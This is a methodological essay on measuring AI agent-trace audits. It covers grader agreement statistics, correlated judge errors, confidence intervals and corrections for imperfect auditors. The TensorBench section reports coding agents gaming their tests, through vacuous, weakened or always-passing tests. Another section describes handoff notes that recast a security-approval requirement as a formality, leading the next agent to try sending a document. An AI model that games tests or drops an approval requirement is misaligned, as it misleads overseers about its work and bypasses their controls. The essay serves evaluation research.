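In the first column, the graders would be expected to agree on 90.5% of traces by chance, so their skill can show only on the few failures, and they agree on just one of those. The low kappa is good reason to doubt that they can reliably pick out the same failures. It is also very unstable. If they had agreed on two failures instead of one, and still passed 95 traces each, kappa would have been 0.37.

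Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa for samples in which nearly everything passes. It calculates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average of the two graders' pass rates. This is small for such samples, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. AC1 is therefore steadier than kappa, but it can give a high score to a useless grader. If a person fails five traces in 100 and the grader passes them all, AC1 is 0.95 and kappa is 0. When there are few failures, the counts of the four pass/fail combinations are more informative than either statistic.

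Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of graders and with missing verdicts, so it suits an audit in which five people each read a different, overlapping part of the traces. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were pooled and paired at random. As the table shows, it is just as sensitive as kappa to a shortage of failures.

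When graders choose between a full pass, an approximate pass and a failure, the agreement measure should penalise confusing neighbouring levels less than confusing a full pass with a failure. Alpha and kappa both have versions for ordered scales. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) uses quadratic-weighted kappa to compare a model's ratings of written explanations with people's. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so on a three-level scale a one-level disagreement counts a quarter as much as a two-level one. The paper also merges the levels into positive and negative and calculates raw agreement, which is easier to understand but ignores disagreements within each group.

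### Who is being compared

Agreement between two runs of the same model measures only how consistent its verdicts are. An auditor that always misunderstands what `!extend` passes on will make the same mistake in every run, so repeated votes by that model can't correct it. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing long agent transcripts. A user can have one model label a transcript once or repeatedly, or have several models label it. Pilditch and colleagues warn that neither stability nor agreement establishes that a label is correct, which requires comparison with a trusted reference.

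Disagreement between two different models can reveal a mistake by either one, but only a reference label shows which model is wrong. When the models agree, they may both be right or may have made the same mistake.

Comparing a model with people comes closer to measuring accuracy, if the people are right. But the overall agreement rate can still hide a bias. In TraceDance, the panel of model judges agreed with people on 81% of pass-or-fail verdicts, about as often as the people agreed with each other, yet Min and colleagues found that the panel tended to give higher scores. Reports of agreement should therefore also include how many traces each grader passed.

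Agreement between people shows whether the criteria are clear enough to apply. If two careful readers often disagree, a model can't match their labels much more often than they match each other's. Peng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between the two groups of human labellers for RuVerBench, who agreed on 90.4% of criteria. That kappa covers research reports and coding traces together, where passes and fails were roughly equal. On the coding traces alone, 83% of the labels are passes, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.66. People trained on the same guideline can also share its mistakes, so high agreement doesn't prove that their labels are accurate.

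### Shared and independent errors

A panel of graders is useful to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they overlapped by an average of only 20.6% on coding traces and 16.1% on research reports. They conclude that the errors come more from each model's tendencies than from the difficulty of the criteria.

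The judges disagree partly because they tend to err in opposite directions. On coding traces, GPT-5.4 was strict, while Gemini and Claude more often overlooked missing steps. Two judges can be wrong about the same criterion only if both wrongly pass it or both wrongly fail it, so a strict judge and a lenient one will rarely make the same mistake. A majority vote of the three can still be wrong, because Gemini and Claude outvote GPT-5.4 if they both overlook the same missing step.

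An overlap of 20.6% is also higher than it sounds. The balanced accuracies of the three judges on coding traces average 87%, so suppose that each is wrong on 13% of criteria. If "overlap" means the errors that two judges share, divided by all the errors that either makes, judges with independent errors would overlap by about 7%. An overlap of 20.6% means that two judges are both wrong on about 4.4% of criteria, compared with 1.7% if their errors were independent. (If it means the share of one judge's errors that the other repeats, chance would give 13%, which is still lower.)

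Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, make this correction for chance systematically. They start from a measure called error consistency:

```
error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)
c_exp = acc1 × acc2 + (1 − acc1) × (1 − acc2)
```

Here *c_obs* is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *acc1* and *acc2* are their accuracies. If two models were each 90% accurate and their errors were unrelated, *c_obs* would still be 82%. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *c_obs* is the same as raw agreement. The formula looks like kappa, but its chance term is based on how often each model is right rather than how often it passes a trace, so it requires reference labels. For the RuVerBench judges, the formula gives about 0.24 under the assumptions above, well above zero but far from 1.

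Goel and colleagues extended the measure to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a second experiment, nine judges marked 39 models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. An outside judge may therefore still favour an agent that makes similar mistakes to its own.

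*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that accurate models share more errors, as do models with the same developer or base architecture. Its main measure is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This measure doesn't work for pass/fail verdicts, because two graders who are both wrong about a trace must have given the same verdict. An audit would instead need to measure how often the graders are wrong about the same traces.

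These findings don't conflict with RuVerBench. Both 2025 papers studied older models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, where shared gaps in knowledge matter more than they do in reading a trace. Even on RuVerBench, the judges' errors overlap more than they would by chance, but a second judge is still of some use.

The overlap makes a majority vote less effective. If three judges were each wrong on 13% of criteria and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on fewer than 5%. With the overlap estimated above, the majority could be wrong on about 4% to 13%, depending on how many errors all three judges share. If half of the errors shared by each pair are shared by all three, the figure is about 9%.

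Two judges might be more useful for deciding what a person should read. Under the same assumptions, they disagree on about 17% of criteria. A person who settled all those disagreements correctly would cut the error rate from 13% to 4.4%, leaving only the errors that both judges make. Whichever model joins GPT-5.6 Sol as second judge of O'Connor's concurrent games, the overlap in their errors should be measured on a few dozen labelled traces that include enough failures.

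### Two judges on 1,393 runs

In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) used two judges and a rule for cases where a judge runs on the same model as the agent. They gave seven coding agents 199 changes to make, mostly new features, in a program for numerical computing. An agent passes if the program's existing tests and any tests the agent added all succeed, so it could pass by writing tests that check nothing.

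Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each audited all 1,393 runs for four signs of gaming: added tests that never use the requested feature, weakened existing tests, changes with no real content, and added tests that pass whatever the code does. They had to quote a line of code or a test for every sign they reported, and then rated the run clean, minor or adversarial. The audit took about 2,800 calls and cost roughly $650.

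GPT-5.5 alone decided the verdicts on the agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Opus 4.7 alone decided those on the agent that ran on GPT-5.5. For the other five agents, a verdict counted only if both judges gave it. Yan and Kjolstad marked the remaining 220 runs as needing review and left them out of the published rates. The last column below shows how far each agent's adversarial rate could move if all its disputed runs turned out one way or the other:

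| Agent's model | Who decides | Runs with a verdict | Adversarial | Possible range over all 199 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 199 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 199 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Both | 196 | 0.5% | 0.5–2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Both | 188 | 0% | 0–6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Both | 141 | 17.0% | 12–41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Both | 138 | 0.7% | 0.5–31% |
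| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Both | 112 | 5.4% | 3–47% |

The upper ends are unlikely because many disputes may have been between "clean" and "minor". But the disputed runs are probably less obvious, and leaving them out makes the agents' records look more certain than they are.

The rule also makes the agents hard to compare. GPT-5.5 found tests that didn't use the requested feature in 13.1% of the Claude Opus 4.7 agent's runs, while the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.4%. The newer agent may have written more such tests, but its runs were counted if one judge flagged them, while the older agent's were counted only if both judges did. Applying both rules to every agent would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in rules.

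Across all runs, the judges' overall verdicts had a kappa of 0.37. They agreed on 95.5% of the GPT-5.5 agent's runs and 79.1% of the other agents' runs, a gap large enough to trigger the researchers' warning about self-preference. Yan and Kjolstad attribute the gap to the lack of variety in the verdicts, since nearly all of this agent's runs were clean. Kappa was in fact lower for this agent, at 0.17 against 0.36, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

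The counts are better evidence than either statistic of whether GPT-5.5 favored its own model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 196 of the GPT-5.5 agent's 199 runs clean, and the two judges disagreed on nine. Claude marked down only three runs, so GPT-5.5 must have marked down at least six that Claude cleared. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5 being lenient toward its own model. These runs have no human labels, so we don't know whether GPT-5.5 was right to mark them down.

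### Letting graders answer "ambiguous"

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a handoff note keeps a requirement in force when one agent passes work to another. In one example, a reviewing agent notes that a document can't go to an outside company without security approval. The handoff note then describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document.

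Their main measure was a checker that combined text matching with status judgements from the model that wrote the note. To test the checker, they gave 240 notes to five model judges from different developers, without telling them the experimental condition or the checker's verdict. Each judge decided whether the note preserved each of four parts of the requirement (the instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it and a safe alternative) and whether the requirement still restricted what the next agent could do. Judges could answer each question "present", "absent" or "ambiguous".

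Sun and colleagues then calculated how often the requirement had lost its force, using three rules for combining the judges' answers and the original checker. They compared 62 notes that should have kept the requirement with 178 that had been put under pressure or only partly repaired:

| Rule | Lost in the 62 notes | Lost in the 178 notes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges' most frequent answer is "absent" | 1.6% | 90.4% | 88.8 |
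| Fewer than four of the five judges answer "present" | 3.2% | 93.8% | 90.6 |
| The most frequent answer is not "present" for all four parts | 32.3% | 97.8% | 65.5 |
| The original checker | 4.8% | 99.4% | 94.6 |

An "ambiguous" answer doesn't count as a loss under the first rule, but counts against the note under the second. These two rules give nearly the same results because the judges answered "ambiguous" only 2.6% of the time on the main question. Under the third rule, 20 of the 62 notes that should have been intact count as having a loss, compared with one under the first. The conclusion that pressure weakens the requirement holds under every rule, but an estimate of how often an intact-looking note fails depends almost entirely on which rule is used.

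Models can agree with each other without agreeing with the checker. When asked who could resolve the problem, pairs of judges gave the same answer 92.7% of the time (Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two graders, was 0.81), but the panel's most frequent answer matched the checker in only 65.2% of cases. Either the checker coded this part badly, as Sun and colleagues suspect, or the five judges shared a reading that the researchers did not intend. Someone would have to read the disputed notes to find out. The researchers used the checker's labels when choosing the 240 notes, so agreement may be lower on notes chosen at random.

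### Settling disagreements

Averaging two verdicts, or asking a third grader to break the tie, gives a result without explaining the disagreement. Adjudication does explain it, and the explanation can be used to improve the rubric. For the relay audit, it could work like this:

1. Two graders independently apply the rubric to a random sample of traces, plus some extra traces that the auditor failed. They don't see each other's verdicts, the auditor's verdict or the name of the agent's model. For every criterion, they record a verdict and the place in the trace that supports it.
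2. An adjudicator compares the records, without knowing which grader is a model, and sorts each disagreement by its cause.
3. The author of the rubric repairs any criteria that allowed two readings, and the graders apply the new version to every trace that the change could affect.
4. The graders try the repaired rubric on new traces, and the audit reports agreement on those.

The recorded places in the trace make the sorting much easier, because the adjudicator can show both graders the same evidence:

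| Cause | How to recognise it | Example from the relay | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread trace | One grader changes the verdict after seeing the evidence | One grader missed that the sixth prompt contains the opening sentence | Correct the verdict and leave the rubric alone |
| Unclear criterion | Both accept the same facts but read the requirement differently | One relay ran before the loop | Rewrite the criterion and regrade |
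| Genuine borderline | Both accept the facts and the requirement, but the case falls close to the line | A relay changes "winter storm" to "severe winter weather" | Record a decision and count the case as borderline |

If graders misread many traces, they probably need better tools or fewer criteria at a time. Many borderline cases suggest that even a perfect grader would leave some uncertainty in the result. Each rewrite of the rubric to eliminate these cases makes the criteria longer and can introduce new disagreements.

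The adjudicator should also check some traces on which the graders agreed, since mistakes they share never appear as disagreements. Transect similarly lets a second model review model labels with low confidence or low agreement, along with a random sample of the rest.

Agreement has to be measured again on new traces because the graders now know the answers to the old ones. In a related precaution, Dong and colleagues used experts' first round of ratings to repair the rubrics in Agent-ValueBench, froze the rubrics, and reported only the ratings from a second round. The agreement from before the repairs is still worth publishing because it shows how the original wording performed.

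Peng and colleagues spent about 500 hours of skilled labour labelling and adjudicating RuVerBench, where the two groups disagreed on roughly 236 of the 2,458 criteria. O'Connor's first set of games has only 24 traces, and code can decide most of the relay criteria, so two people could probably grade the whole set.

### Whether a model may replace a person

To decide whether a model can take over after people have graded a sample, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) proposes comparing the model with the people it would replace. A fixed threshold, such as 90% agreement, is a poor test because people may agree with each other on only 80% of difficult cases.

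The test leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person's verdicts and the model's with those of the remaining people. The model wins if its verdicts match theirs at least as well as the missing person's do, with a small allowance in the model's favour because people cost more. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets and found that models could sometimes replace people. The models included GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

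The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which is awkward if the traces are long and the graders have divided them up. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a fixed number of human verdicts for each and replaces one of them with the model's. If agreement within the mixed groups is not meaningfully worse than agreement within the all-human groups, the model passes, which supports using it in place of a human grader. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task, so passing on one kind of criterion does not justify trusting the model with another.

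Both tests take human agreement as the standard, so they penalise a model for noticing something that all the people missed. They can also mislead when the sample contains few failures. In the example of 100 relay traces, the two people each failed five traces and agreed with each other on 92. A model that passed every trace would agree with each of them on 95, so it would score better than either person despite finding no faults. Chance-corrected agreement would reveal this problem, as would a sample with many failed traces.

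O'Connor's 24 original runs are too few for this test if each trace counts as one item. Counting each criterion separately would give more items, but verdicts on the same trace are not independent, because a grader who misunderstands the program may get several wrong. Adding pilot runs and programs with planted faults would be a better way to reach 100 items.

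## From verdicts to a pass rate

Most audits produce one figure, the share of traces that passed. This can differ from the rate at which the agent follows the pattern because the audit covers only a few runs (sampling error) and because the auditor misjudges some of them (grader error). Auditing more runs reduces sampling error but not the auditor's bias.

### What eight trials can show

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For *k* passes in *n* traces, the Wilson interval is

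```
(k + z²/2) / (n + z²)  ±  z / (n + z²) × √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 )
```

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. The textbook alternative, based on the normal distribution, is *k/n* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For O'Connor's first set of games, they give:

| Game | Passes | Wilson interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 8 of 8 | 68–100% | 100–100% |
| Twenty questions | 7 of 8 | 53–98% | 65–110% |
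| Relay | 4 of 8 | 22–78% | 15–85% |

After eight successes in eight trials, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width at 100%, and after seven successes its interval extends to 110%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the approximation's coverage is erratic and recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reached much the same conclusion from simulated benchmark results. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, also did badly on small samples. O'Connor uses Wilson intervals for the coding benchmarks, but the main text reports the game results as counts without intervals.

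The intervals for the auction and the relay overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the two rates differ. If the rates were the same, chance would divide the 12 passes and four fails at least this unevenly between the two games 7.7% of the time (Fisher's exact test), which falls short of the usual 5% standard. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely gives a 98.5% probability that the auction's rate is higher. Bowyer and colleagues found Fisher's test too cautious on small samples and the Bayesian intervals about right, so there is some evidence that GPT-5.4 passes the auction more often than the relay. But this is the largest of the three gaps between games, and a gap picked for its size after seeing the results will probably shrink with more runs. The other two gaps could easily be chance (*p* = 0.28 for twenty questions against the relay, and 1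 for the auction against twenty questions).

Changing one verdict can affect the result more than changing the statistical test. If the trace with the setup relay fails under a strict reading of the loop criterion, the relay's pass count drops to three, and *p* for the comparison with the auction falls from 0.077 to 0.026.

The concurrent games have 24 runs per model. Counting full and partial credit, the interval for the pass rate is 21–57% for GPT-5.4 and 74–98% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap that chance would almost never produce (*p* < 0.001). Counting only full credit, the intervals are 4–31% and 21–57%, and *p* is 0.09. These figures indicate what to expect from more runs of the same three games. They are weaker evidence of how well the models orchestrate in general, because three games are a sample of only three tasks, and GPT-5.4's results ranged from one success in eight runs on one game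 to five in eight on another. For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues warn against pooling different tasks as if they were one large sample.

### From the observed rate to the true one

Now suppose there are enough traces to ignore sampling error. Let *p* be the true pass rate, *Se* (sensitivity) the share of true passes that the auditor recognises, and *Sp* (specificity) the share of true fails that it recognises. The auditor passes a share *Se* of the good traces, and wrongly passes a share 1 − *Sp* of the bad ones. The observed pass rate *q* is therefore

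```
q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)
```

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

```
p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)
```

If an auditor with *Se* = 0.95 and *Sp* = 0.80 passes 60% of traces, the true rate is 0.40/0.75, or 53%. The auditor's two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is 80%. It overestimates rates below 80% and underestimates rates above it, so good and bad agents look more alike than they are.

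*Se* and *Sp* have to describe verdicts on whole traces. RuVerBench measures accuracy on single criteria, which can't go straight into the formula because errors compound over a whole rubric. Error rates from another task can also mislead. For example, GPT-5.5's error rates with tools on the hard AgentHorizon recordings would turn its seven passes in eight games of twenty questions into an estimated true pass rate of 125%.

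#### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect auditor and 0 for one that passes good and bad traces equally often. When *J* is 0, the observed rate doesn't depend on how often the agent succeeds, so the true pass rate can't be recovered from it. When *J* is near 0, the formula magnifies small errors. For example, an auditor with *Se* = 0.60 and *Sp* = 0.50 has a *J* of 0.1, so each percentage point of error in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten points. In the tests on software patches described earlier, the median figures for GPT-6 Sol give a *J* of about 0.38, and those for GPT-5 mini about 0.21.

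*Se* and *Sp* are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, carry that uncertainty into the interval. Leaving out a small-sample adjustment, the variance of the corrected rate is

```
[ q(1 − q)/n  +  (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m0  +  p² × Se(1 − Se)/m1 ]  /  (Se + Sp − 1)²
```

where *n* is the number of traces with only the auditor's verdict, and *m1* and *m0* are the numbers of labelled passes and fails. Say the auditor passes 60% of 1,000 traces, and *Se* = 0.95 and *Sp* = 0.80 come from another 80 traces, of which people passed 42 and failed 38. Treating *Se* and *Sp* as exact gives 53%, plus or minus 4 points. With their uncertainty included, the margin is 10 points. The 80 human labels on their own would give a margin of 11, so the thousand machine verdicts have bought almost nothing.

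Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labelling alone. If *Se* and *Sp* are equal and the auditor can give unlimited verdicts, both must be at least about 0.85. At 0.85 the correction helps only when the true rate is near 50%, and at 0.90 it helps when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task.

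In simulations with *Se* = 0.9 and *Sp* = 0.7, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate nearly always missed it. They also suggest labelling a small pilot set and using it to decide how many more passes and fails to label. An audit with a high pass rate usually needs more labelled passes, unless the auditor is much worse at recognising fails.

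### When the auditor errs differently on each agent

Comparisons between agents are more fragile. Take two agents that both follow the pattern in 50% of runs. The auditor recognises 95% of the true passes of each, but 90% of the first agent's failures and only 70% of the second's. The observed rates are

```
first agent:    0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 52.5%
second agent:   0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 62.5%
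```

The second agent appears ten points better but is no better. With 1,000 traces each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 14 points, and a larger audit would only narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate. The example is plausible, since Li's judges were more lenient towards failed patches from the stronger agents.

Correcting both agents with one shared pair of error rates widens the false gap between them. With the average *Sp* of 0.80, the corrected rates are 43.3% and 56.7%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 13. Using each agent's own error rates brings both back to 50%, but this requires a labelled sample for each agent.

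Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same thing in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The correct answers were known. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals:

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
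|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ (explained below), separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the raw verdicts put the worse model ahead, and the shared correction widened its lead, giving an interval far from the true difference. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating *J* separately for each model, and the difference between the two, before trusting any corrected comparison. This check would have caught the biology failure but not the one in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in *J* included zero and the shared correction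 still produced a false lead. Finding no clear difference in *J* is therefore weak evidence that the shared correction is safe, especially when the models are nearly tied.

O'Connor's concurrent games therefore need a labelled sample for each of the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed only two of its 24 runs, so even labelling all of them might not give a usable estimate of *Sp*. But once people have labelled all 24, they can calculate the pass rate directly from the labels, without *Sp*.

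### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate *Se* and *Sp* at all. It measures how far the auditor's pass rate is from the human one on a labelled sample, and shifts the auditor's rate on the remaining traces by that amount:

```
p = (auditor's rate on unlabelled traces)
    + (human rate − auditor's rate, both on labelled traces)
```

Suppose the auditor passes 60% of the 1,000 unlabelled traces. On the 80 labelled ones, people pass 42 and the auditor passes 47, a gap of 6.25 percentage points. The estimated pass rate is therefore 60 − 6.25, or about 54%. If the labelled traces are a random sample, this estimate is unbiased even with a bad auditor, though it will be noisier.

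A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight the auditor deserves:

```
p = (human rate on labelled traces)
    + λ × (auditor's rate on unlabelled − auditor's rate on labelled traces)
```

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how strongly the auditor's verdicts correlate with those labels. In the example it is about 0.7, which gives 52.5 + 0.7 × 1.25, or 53.4%. As the auditor's verdicts approach random guesses, the best λ goes to zero and the estimate reverts to the one from human labels alone, which does not happen with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

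With the figures of the running example, the methods compare like this:

| Method | What has to be true | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw auditor rate | The auditor's errors cancel out | 3 points, around a rate that is 7 points too high |
| Human labels alone | The labelled traces are a random sample | 11 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | *Se* and *Sp* are the same on labelled and unlabelled traces | 10 points |
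| PPI | The average gap between verdict and label is the same on both | 8 points |
| PPI++ | The labelled traces are a random sample | 7 points |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this order holds generally for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples. PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and well-tuned PPI++ has the smallest variance any standard method can achieve. In their simulations, when *Se* and *Sp* were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

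They also tried the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and treated 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The intervals were meant to contain the true rate 90% of the time. For several combinations of judge and pair, intervals around the raw rate never contained it in 1,000 random splits. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as intended and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is wide enough to be almost uninformative. But the ordinary formula would have given intervals of roughly 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 labelled human votes alone, so these judges, whose *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing.

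#### Labels from a different set of traces

Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI. Lee and colleagues point out that it still works when the labelled set and the audited traces have different pass rates, provided the auditor's error rates on good traces and on bad traces are the same in both. In their simulation, the true pass rate was 50% in the audited traces and 25% to 75% in the labelled set, and PPI was biased but Rogan–Gladen was not. This matters when nearly every trace passes. A random sample of 80 might then contain only four failures, which is too few to estimate the auditor's *Sp*. Whoever runs the audit may want to add failures from elsewhere to the labelled set, which changes its pass rate.

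Planted faults can supply the extra failures, but they may violate the same assumption. Mohammadi's judge, for example, was much better at catching planted early stops than natural ones. An *Sp* measured on the planted set would be too high for natural failures, which would make the corrected pass rate too high as well. Extra failures should therefore be natural where possible. An alternative is to label more of the traces that the auditor failed and then weight them down, which keeps the sample representative.

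*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. One version lets those rates vary between groups of outputs. For a trace audit, the groups might be short runs and runs with error recovery, which are probably harder to audit.

### A limit on what the auditor can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ask how many human labels a model judge can replace under the best possible method of combining the two. They consider yes-or-no verdicts, a random sample of human-labelled cases, and any number of further verdicts from the judge. The estimate must be unbiased and cannot use features of individual cases.

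The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

```
1 / (1 − ρ²)
```

and PPI++ reaches this limit as the number of verdicts grows. Their main theorem concerns a judge whose accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the true score of the model it judges. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2. A million verdicts and 50 human labels are then worth no more than 100 human labels.

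For a trace audit, whether the condition holds depends on how the auditor's accuracy on whole traces compares with the agent's true pass rate. Suppose the auditor is right 90% of the time on both good and bad traces. If the agent's pass rate is 92%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's in the concurrent games with partial credit, the condition holds and the multiplier is about 1.5. If the pass rate is 37.5%, like GPT-5.4's, the condition doesn't hold and the multiplier is about 2.7, so the same auditor saves more work on the weaker agent.

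High accuracy, like high raw agreement, means little when failures are rare, whereas ρ measures whether the auditor can tell passes from failures.

With unlimited verdicts and a random labelled sample, the variance of the Rogan–Gladen corrected rate is (1/ρ² − 1) times the variance of the rate from human labels alone. That factor is below 1 only if ρ² is above 0.5. So under the theorem's condition, the corrected rate is never more precise than the rate from human labels alone.

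Dorner and colleagues measured how much judges saved in practice on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below 2 even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it judged. Letting judges give probabilities instead helped a little. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age.

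If the auditor makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises to 2/ε, so an auditor with a quarter of the agent's error rate could in principle make the labels as informative as a set eight times as large. An error rate that much lower is plausible for relay traces, which are easier to check than to produce, but not for a multiple-choice test, where a judge has to know the answer. Checking some of the criteria with code also helps, because it leaves the auditor fewer chances to err.

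The limit applies only to estimating a rate. An auditor that can't replace many labels may still find the six broken traces in a thousand that a developer wants to repair.

### What to report

A reader can repeat or correct an audit only with the materials behind the pass rate. Fiedler gives a checklist for the statistical part, which asks for the estimator, the design of the labelled sample, the judge's error rates with intervals, and a statement of which sources of randomness the main interval covers. A trace audit needs some further items:

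| Item | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The rubric, with its rule for combining criteria and any changes made during grading | Decide whether a pass means what the headline suggests |
| The complete audit prompt, including any description of the programming language | Rerun the audit, and look for hints about the hoped-for result |
| The auditor's exact version, reasoning effort, tools and number of votes | Separate a change in the agents from a change in the auditor |
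| The full traces, with the prompt of every model call | Check a disputed verdict, or try another auditor |
| Counts at each level for each agent and task, including runs that crashed or timed out | Apply a stricter or looser standard |
| The verdict on each criterion of each trace | Recount after dropping a criterion |
| The human-labelled sample, how the traces were chosen, and a table of labels against verdicts for each agent | Calculate *Se*, *Sp* and *J*, and correct the rate |

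The last row should contain counts, not just an agreement rate. When comparing models, it also helps to give both agents the same tasks and publish the paired results for each task. Readers can then see whether a difference comes only from a few hard tasks, and the interval for the difference is usually narrower.

If the labelled sample shows a low *J*, or one that differs a lot between agents, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result. Publishing the traces is even more important because the companies that run auditor models eventually withdraw old versions, and then nobody can repeat the original verdicts.
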